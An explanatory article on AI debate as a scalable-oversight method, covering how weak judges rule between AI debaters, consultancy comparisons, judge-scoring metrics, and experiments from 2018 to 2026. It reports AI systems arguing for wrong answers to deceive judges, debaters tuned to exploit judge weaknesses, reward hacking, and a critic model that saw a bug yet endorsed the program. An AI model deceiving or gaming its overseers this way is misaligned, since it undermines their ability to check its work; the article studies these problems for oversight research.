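# Can an automated judge pick the correct side of an AI debate?

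## What does the judge of an AI debate do, and how is its accuracy measured?

AI debate is a procedure for checking answers that are hard to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge decides which of them is right. The judge may be a person or a language model (a system such as ChatGPT that reads and writes text). Researchers usually choose a judge that is weaker than the debaters, because they study debate mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

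In an invented example, a tenant who moved in this March wants to know whether her sixty-page lease lets her sublet her flat this summer. Both debaters have the lease. The judge, a small language model, has only the question and whatever the debaters quote, and a program checks that each quotation really is in the lease. The first debater argues yes and quotes clause 14, which permits subletting. The second argues no and quotes a schedule at the back that suspends clause 14 for the first year of a tenancy. The first debater replies that the schedule covers only commercial lettings, and the second quotes the schedule's heading, "Residential tenancies". The judge picks "no". The researchers mark the verdict correct because it matches a lawyer's answer they have on file.

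The judge reached the correct answer without reading the lease because the dispute had narrowed to a two-word heading. It still had to recognize that the heading refutes the reply. A judge that decided on clause 14 alone, or that preferred the first debater's prose, would have wrongly concluded that the tenant could sublet.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game that later experiments adapt. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides who won, perhaps under the instruction that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. The verdicts train the agents, which improve by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. After training,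 the agent can answer the question without a debate.

AI debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. They treat the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting.

Their own example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali; the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before it, so the debate follows a single line of argument and never lists everything there is to say about two destinations. It ends when one side sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind.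 (An analogy with complexity theory suggests that such a chain could settle questions far beyond the judge's own reach.)

The judge of an AI debate must rule against an agent if any one of its arguments is flawed, whereas a speaker in an ordinary argument can lose one point and still win. Irving and colleagues expected that human judges might find this rule unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally appealing argument after another argument from the same agent had failed.

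### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue like this, so the first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge in *AI safety via debate* was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a digit. The researchers trained it beforehand on random pixels from the inked part of each image. It picked the right digit from ten possibilities 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

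They then froze the judge and let two players choose the pixels. Both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had its six or four pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel. The players were search programs that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and could query the judge during the search. They served as stand-ins for near-perfect debaters.

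When both players had to declare their digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter web article of the same name, offers the intuition that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than ones that convincingly show a lie.

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% slightly overstates the benefit of debate, though, because the judge compares only two claims when the players declare their digits, whereas the unaided judge had to choose among all ten digits. This was partly offset by letting the liar try all nine false digits and win if any of them worked. A second version allows a closer comparison. It dropped the declarations and kept the ten-way choice, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. The honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with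 four, so debate added about 15 and 11.5 points. When the honest player moved first with four pixels, it won 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

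The experiment also set a pattern for later work by letting the debaters see more than the judge, which is called information asymmetry. The researchers did this because they had no debaters that could reason better than a judge. The lease example has the same asymmetry. Results from this set-up may not carry over to debaters whose only advantage is better reasoning.

### "Multi-agent debate" is mostly something else

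Many papers with "debate" in the title describe a different procedure. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of ChatGPT reached 81.8% accuracy on short arithmetic problems after two rounds, compared with 67.0% for a single copy. The copies are not opponents and nobody judges them. They usually converge on an answer, and when they don't, such a system can take a vote.

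In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no generally accepted definition of multi-agent debate. The agents decide the answer collectively in 52.3% of the catalogued systems, and a designated judge decides it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two methods, usually by calling in a judge when the agents fail to agree.

Even when a debate has a judge, the judge's job may differ from the one in the lease example. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), the judge checks after each round whether the debaters have reached a correct solution. If they never do, it extracts a final answer from the transcript. The adjudicator in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) is told to pick the better of two candidate answers, or the one closer to correct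 if both are wrong, so it cannot reject both.

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, had GPT-5-mini score each argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual grounding, clarity and the handling of counterarguments, and then favoured the answer whose arguments had the highest average score. This helped most when the debaters were small models, which they attributed to the strength of the judge. Scalable oversight concerns the opposite case, where the judge is weaker than the debaters, and this result provides little evidence about it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, make the same distinction between discussion that ends in a vote and what they call judge-mediated debate, which is the subject here.

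### Sides, turns and comparison conditions

Judged debates differ in who picks the sides. When sides are assigned, the experimenter gives one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees a disagreement, but one debater may have to defend an answer it doesn't believe. In the 2018 proposal, the agents chose their own sides and could even argue for the same answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried an intermediate version called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. In Elasky and colleagues' version, a proposer writes its own answer and a critic is free to agree or disagree, so the judge must decide whether that one answer is right instead of choosing between two.

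Debaters can write their statements simultaneously, seeing only earlier rounds, or sequentially, so that the second speaker can reply to the first within the round and gets the last word. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. It also withheld each statement until both were ready. The debaters were people, and the dishonest one often took longer to write, so the delay could have revealed who was lying.

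A judge's score is hard to interpret unless we know what the judge would have scored without the debate. The simplest comparison is direct question answering, in which the judge answers alone. Under information asymmetry, where only the debaters can read the text, the judge's accuracy without the text serves as a floor, and its accuracy after reading the whole text is close to a ceiling.

The other standard comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may question it, but nobody argues the other side. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a rater who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge is in roughly the same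 position as anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. A real chatbot, however, is not assigned the wrong answer half the time.

That last feature makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study. In open consultancy, a fairer version, the consultant argues for the answer it favours. But in the same study the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, favoured the correct answer on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, so a judge could have scored 88% simply by always agreeing with it.

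### What a verdict is for

The simplest use of a verdict is to choose an answer, as when the tenant reads "no" and does not sublet. Verdicts on many questions can also be used to grade a model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides. They convert win rates into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Because a win rate can be computed without an answer key, it measures persuasion, and a further check is needed to show whether the persuasive debater was right.

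The third use is as a reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled a Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge eight times on each exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution's author, the author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm in training, because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good work.

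### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the verdict matches the known correct answer. Measuring it requires an answer key, which is why many experiments use exam questions, programming problems or mathematics. The key usually covers only the final answer. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, a judge that accepted a right answer reached by bad reasoning counted as correct.

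When each debater is assigned one of two answers, accuracy is easy to interpret because random guessing scores 50% on average. A judge that always picks the first speaker also averages 50%, provided the experimenter randomises the order. Khan and colleagues compute accuracy on debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has the more capable debater. For consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer and its accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one. A judge that always accepts the consultant's answer scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, so it averages 50%.

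Accuracy ignores confidence. Michael and colleagues therefore asked their human judges for probabilities and scored them by

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Leaving the length penalty aside, a judge who is 70% sure and right scores about −0.5. One who is 99% sure and wrong scores about −6.6. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe.

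Accuracy is misleading when the judge rules on one proposed answer at a time and most proposals are right. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 80% but catches no errors. A judge that accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones has an accuracy of 84%, only 4 percentage points higher.

Two other scores separate these judges better. Both start from four counts: true positives (TP, right answers accepted), true negatives (TN, wrong answers rejected), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). In these terms

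$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 computes one score for the right answers and one for the wrong answers, and takes the plain average:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, for a judge that is always wrong, through 0, for verdicts unrelated to the truth, to 1:

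$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\,C\,W\,R}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of answers the judge accepts (TP + FP) and $R$ the number it rejects (TN + FN), while $C$ is the number of right answers (TP + FN) and $W$ the number of wrong ones (TN + FP).

The discerning judge has TP = 70, FN = 10, TN = 14 and FP = 6. Its macro-F1 is 0.77, the average of its F1 scores for right answers (140/156, or 0.90) and wrong answers (28/44, or 0.64). Its MCC is (980 − 60)/√(76 × 80 × 20 × 24) = 920/1,708, or about 0.54. The table also includes a lenient judge that accepts every right answer and rejects only 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

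| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 (by convention) |
| Lenient | 16 | 0 | 84% | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Discerning | 6 | 10 | 84% | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The lenient and discerning judges have the same accuracy, although the lenient judge accepts 16 errors and the discerning judge accepts 6. For the judge that accepts everything, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, so its MCC is conventionally set to 0.

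*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC for unbalanced data because it is high only when all four confusion-matrix counts are good. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC for their training study partly for that reason. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, arguing that accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict. Macro-F1 scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same formula. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found two formulas in use under that name, with results that can differ by as much as 0.5.

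False positives do more harm than false negatives in training, but neither score reflects this, because swapping the FP and FN counts in either formula leaves the result unchanged. It is therefore useful to know the two error rates separately. The discerning judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 12.5% of right ones. These errors also distort grades. If this judge grades one model that is right 80% of the time and another that is right 50% of the time, with the same error rates on both, it accepts 76% of the first model's answers and about 59% of the second's. The true gap of 30 points then appears as about 17.

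## How often did judges pick the correct side in the experiments of 2022 to 2024?

In experiments from 2022 to 2024, judges of debates about short stories picked the correct side about 68% to 88% of the time. Whether debate helped depends on how well the same judges did without it.

All the main studies drew on QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A question counts as hard if most people answer it incorrectly after 45 seconds with the text but correctly after reading it properly. The researchers usually kept only two answers to each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one.

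### Arguments for hurried readers, 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to decide. They could open the whole story during that time, so only the time limit kept them from finding the answer.

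The workers rotated through three conditions. With the story alone, they chose correctly on 62.5% to 70.2% of questions, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised the range to 72.3% to 74.0%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 67.7% to 71.7%. Of the 91 workers the researchers surveyed, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

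The two sides in this experiment never answered each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32 freelancers and had up to five minutes per judgement. With the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong about 17% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With the opening arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and after the rebuttals 72.2%, with about 20% wrong. The drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Reviewers gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing is not an obvious explanation for the lack of improvement.

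These experiments were a demanding test of debate. The comparison group already had the best quotations, and every judge could look things up in the story, so an argument could help only by clarifying evidence the judges could already see.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story, 2023

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants at New York University, including 12 undergraduates on the debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge could comment, ask questions and decide when to stop.

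The judges picked the correct side in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time. The judges began with almost no basis for choosing a side, and their initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The highest accuracy they could have reached was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters considered some official answers arguable or wrong.

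Consultancy failed mainly because the consultant controlled the evidence. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key passage from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to produce that passage. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%).

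In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could expose a lie in the other's opening. An error could have more than one cause. The judges' final confidence was off by an average of 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Even in debates, judges were overconfident when they were most certain, as verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

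When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 GPT-4 debates and 80% of 76 GPT-4 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). The high consultancy score therefore owed much to this weakness, and a more capable consultant would probably lower it.

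The human result also calls for some caution. The researchers started the debates in February 2023 but didn't devise the consultancy condition until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks for this, but the ten-point gap would be weak evidence on its own.

### Model debaters and persuasiveness, 2024

Khan and colleagues found a similar gap the next year with different people and AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo argue both sides for three rounds over a QuALITY story hidden from the judges, while a program checked the quotations. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, across debate and consultancy. The researchers also used language models as judges.

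| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, because nobody could fairly judge the same question twice, and the 89% comes from QuALITY's own readers. The figures in the top row are therefore only roughly comparable. The gap between debate and consultancy is more reliable, because it appeared in every preliminary experiment that included both conditions, even though the researchers kept changing the prompts, models and word limits. Allowing the human judges to ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates.

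The human judges were somewhat underconfident in debates. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge, so its confidence is a poorer guide to which verdicts to discard.

The study's most influential finding concerns debaters made more persuasive without retraining, by a method called best-of-N. The debater drafts, say, 16 versions of its next argument. A second model, which cannot see the story and is not told which answer is correct, estimates how likely a judge is to side with each version. The debater then submits the highest-rated one.

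Using this and a related method, the researchers built 20 debaters from four language models and rated their persuasiveness in a tournament. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the correct side more often when the debaters were more persuasive. Extra persuasiveness helped the copy arguing for the correct answer more than it helped its opponent. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

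The 2018 proposal predicts this result if lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the result is weaker evidence than it appears. The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was the language model it was built from, so the more persuasive debaters were also better readers, and better reading alone could raise accuracy. All the debaters had also been through training that rewards honesty, which may have handicapped the copy defending the wrong answer. Finally, choosing the best of 16 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than training debaters to win does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested debaters trained this way.

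### Nine tasks and weaker judges, 2024

Quanta Magazine described the work by Khan's group and a July 2024 Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues as the first empirical evidence that debate between two language models helps a judge recognise the truth. The DeepMind study shows how much this depends on the task.

Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. These were a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, a set of very hard science questions for which the debaters received an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. In five tasks, the debaters had no extra information. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanation. The ninth task combined text with images that everyone could see. The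 judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, which was the only judge that could read images.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the difference was statistically significant for the images. Debate compared much less favorably with direct question answering.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
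|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows are the relevant ones for scalable oversight, because their judges are weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. When no text was hidden from them, those judges gained little or nothing from debate. Gemma 7B was apparently too weak to make use of a debate. Even on the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

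Debate made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when it judged copies of itself on tasks with no hidden information. Khan and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with GPT-4. When it judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, it scored below the best method without debate on all but TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A judge in this position could have produced either side's arguments itself, so the transcript gives it little new information, and half of the transcript is a case for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues also found that Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better with GPT-4 debaters than when it answered alone.

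Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training is partly responsible. Developers train and test language models heavily on answering questions, but judging a debate is an unfamiliar task, so training models to judge might change the result. This is plausible, but they did not train any judges to test it. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to the problem of the weaker judge, using a proposer and a critic.

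Persuasiveness also mattered less than in Khan's experiments. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were modestly more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but on the other tasks, the debaters hardly differed in persuasiveness.

### Why hidden information matters

The pattern across these studies makes sense if we distinguish quotations from arguments. In the lease example, the quoted heading gave the judge a fact that it could not have worked out itself and did not have to take on trust. A selective quotation can still mislead, but the other side can quote the text that was left out.

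Suppose the judge has the whole lease and has read it. A debater who points to the schedule may help by showing the judge something it overlooked. But if the dispute is over how two clauses interact, the debater can only offer reasoning, and the judge has to check that reasoning with the same abilities that left it unsure.

Kenton and colleagues found judges failing at this kind of check. They read 12 debates about formal logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. The puzzles used simple, invented premises, and the judge could see all of them. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not recognise the refutation.

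Khan and colleagues ran debates over stories hidden from the judge, in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments let the dishonest side explain away the evidence. Parrish and colleagues found much the same in 2022. Excerpts helped their readers, who were short of time, but arguments did not.

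Extra rounds did little to improve model judges' accuracy either. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and in Khan's experiments model judges did best after one or two. These results suggest that the judges' accuracy did not depend mainly on rebuttal.

Debate seems to do more than deliver quotations. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the debaters did, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. Debate adds a second party with a motive to find the passage that the first would prefer to leave out. That is useful when a judge cannot read all the material, such as a company's entire email archive.

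It is less clear whether the benefit carries over to a judge who can read everything and still not understand it. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an experiment on this problem, in which people who could not program judged debates between language models about coding questions. Showing such judges another line of the program does not tell them what the line does. A debater could instead give them new evidence by running the program and showing the output. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need tools of this sort, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

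### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The most consistent result of these years is that debate beats consultancy. How much this result matters depends on whether consultancy is a fair comparison. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that it is not, because the consultant cannot choose its side. Roger proposed training a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it pick which side to argue.

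The argument is easiest to see with numbers. Let $c_c$ be the chance that the judge accepts the consultant's case for the correct answer, and $c_i$ the chance that it accepts the case for the incorrect one. In ordinary consultancy, judge accuracy is

$$\frac{c_c + (1 - c_i)}{2}$$

If the judge accepts 90% of honest cases and 80% of dishonest ones, its accuracy is (0.9 + 0.2)/2, or 55%, close to the 54% that GPT-4-Turbo scored as a judge of consultancies. If the consultant knows these odds for each question and wants only to be believed, it will always argue for the correct answer, because the judge is more likely to accept it. After training, Roger would take the consultant's choice as the final answer. In this example that choice is always right, even though the judge's individual verdicts are only slightly better than chance.

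The scheme fails on questions where the false answer is easier to argue convincingly, because the consultant always picks the wrong answer if $c_i$ exceeds $c_c$. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, replied that there is no reason to assume the truth has the advantage when a consultant argues alone. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either one. In a debate, the same judge sees both and can accept only one. An argument that is convincing on its own may not be convincing next to the opposing argument, so its persuasiveness in a consultancy is weak evidence of its persuasiveness in a debate.

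Both points seem right. In reply, Khan explains why an opponent could help a judge, but this does not justify using assigned-side consultancy as a stand-in for an ordinary chatbot. Another reply to Roger was a proposal to compare open consultancy with an equally open debate.

Kenton and colleagues made roughly that comparison, though no model in their study chose which side to argue. They reused their existing transcripts and checked which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked the question directly. They counted a consultancy as open if the consultant happened to have been assigned that answer. In a debate, they called the debater assigned that answer the "protagonist".

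The first version of the paper reported that judges in open consultancy usually agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were a little less likely to accept a correct protagonist and much more likely to reject a mistaken one. Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy on the tasks with a hidden text, and about equally accurate in both on the rest. Roger questioned these results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, which led Kenton and colleagues to find and correct errors in them. The original comparison therefore deserves less weight than the rest of the study.

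Two methods with similar accuracy can let through very different numbers of errors, as the lenient and discerning judges did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right on 880 of 1,000 questions. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the model's right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones, which makes 836 + 24 = 860 correct verdicts. In open debate, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, which makes 792 + 60 = 852. Debate is slightly less accurate, but the judge accepts only 60 wrong answers instead of 96. Someone who wants a single answer would do better to trust the model, which is right 880 times, but debate is clearly better for finding the model's mistakes.

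This comparison did not test Roger's proposal, because it sorted transcripts from a model that had not been trained to be convincing. Roger wanted to know whether training a consultant to be convincing, while letting it choose its side, would teach it to argue for what it believes or for whatever is easiest to defend.

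## When does a critic help a weaker judge?

An opponent looks more useful than it is when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer, or when the judge cannot see the evidence. Elasky and colleagues removed both conditions in experiments published in May 2026. Their judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer, and the debaters have no assigned side.

The proposer solves the task and submits its answer. The critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the answer, usually with reasons. Each then writes two speeches without seeing the other's speech from the same round. The weaker judge then rules on the proposer's answer. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Two shorter conditions leave out the speeches, and the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first assessment.

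The tasks came from two collections with reliable answer keys. CodeContests+ supplied 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to check whether a program works. ARC-AGI-2 supplied 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another, then produce the exact output for a new grid.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
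|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

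With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the safer estimate. Accuracy also rose by 7 to 11 points on the three successful pairings, so the result does not depend on using macro-F1. The experiment was too small to rule out a gain of 3 to 5 points on the other two pairings.

Extra text does not explain the improvement, at least on code. With two independent consultants instead of one, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did no better and the Qwen3-4B judge did 5.6 points worse.

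### Which mistakes the critic removed

Most of the gain over consultancy came from rejecting wrong answers more often. On the three successful pairings, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, from 18.3% to 8.3% and from 27.7% to 18.5%. The share that rejected a right answer hardly changed.

These percentages look small because most proposals were right. Of the wrong answers alone, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted roughly 61% in consultancy and 33% in debate, while Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% and 47%. Debate was a large improvement, but training on Opus 4.5's debate verdicts would still have rewarded nearly half of the wrong answers.

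When Gemini 3 Flash judged the puzzles from the proposed grid alone, it rejected many correct grids, presumably because it could rarely solve the puzzles itself. Adding the proposer's explanation cut these wrongful rejections from 10.8% of verdicts to 0.8%, but it also led the judge to accept more wrong grids. Adding a critic then reduced those wrongful acceptances without bringing the wrongful rejections back.

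Opus 4.5 rejected answers even more readily when it saw them without any argument, and wrongly rejected a correct grid in 21% of its verdicts. Compared with that condition, the critic helped mainly by confirming that correct grids were correct. It also made Opus 4.5 slightly more likely to accept wrong ones.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when given only the answer. On the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's macro-F1 works out to about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the unaided judge. On the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was not meaningfully better than the judge.

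A critic has little to add when the judge is also good at checking answers, even if the critic is better at checking answers than at producing them. Every debater was better at checking, since they solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly.

Second, the judge must verify the critic's statements rather than just summarise what each side said and decide whom to believe. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of correct verdicts. Adding a critic lowered the rate from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss-20B judge and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

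A critic therefore seems to have made the two weaker judges less thorough. The size of the drop is more reliable than the exact percentages, because no person checked Claude's labels.

There is little evidence for two separate conditions. Both held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. Pairing a judge that never checked with a far better critic would help separate them, but none of the five pairings did this. The researchers call the pattern a hypothesis.

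### Two debates in detail

One programming problem is to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, when every other node is a child of the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$, so it would print "Yes" for some impossible totals.

The critic, Qwen3.5-122B, traced five inputs, reported that all of them passed, and agreed with the proposer. One of those inputs, $n = 2$ and $s = 2$, was impossible. The critic noticed this while preparing its first speech, reasoned that its instructions forbade changing position, and defended the program anyway. The proposer then dismissed the case as extreme.

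The Qwen3.5-35B judge tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, an input that neither debater had used. It worked out that the program would print "Yes" with a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5. It ruled that the program was wrong and that the critic had been wrong to endorse it, citing the critic's faulty trace.

This is a good example of a judge checking for itself, but not of a critic persuading a judge. According to the paper's commentary, the critic raised the lower bound as an objection, but in the full transcript it agrees throughout. The paper's showcase puzzle is another case where the critic's working was more useful than its conclusion. The critic noticed that one quarter of the proposed grid was a copy of the input, but dropped the objection and agreed. Opus 4.5 took up the objection, compared the grid with the worked examples and overruled both debaters.

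The contrasting example comes from gpt-oss. The task is to find how many grid points must be blocked to cut off every point within distance $n$ of the origin from the points farther out. The proposer's program rounded $n$ up to a power of two and multiplied by four. That gives the right answers for the problem statement's examples, 1, 2 and 3, but for $n = 4$ the program prints 16 instead of 20.

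The critic correctly disagreed with the proposer, but for a bad reason. It misread the program as printing $4n$ and accepted the proposer's power-of-two formula as correct. The gpt-oss-20B judge saw that the program did not print $4n$ and dismissed the objection. It then drew up a table of test cases, but took the expected values from the proposer's formula, so the program was bound to pass. One case was $n = 10$, where the program prints 64 and the correct answer is 56. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

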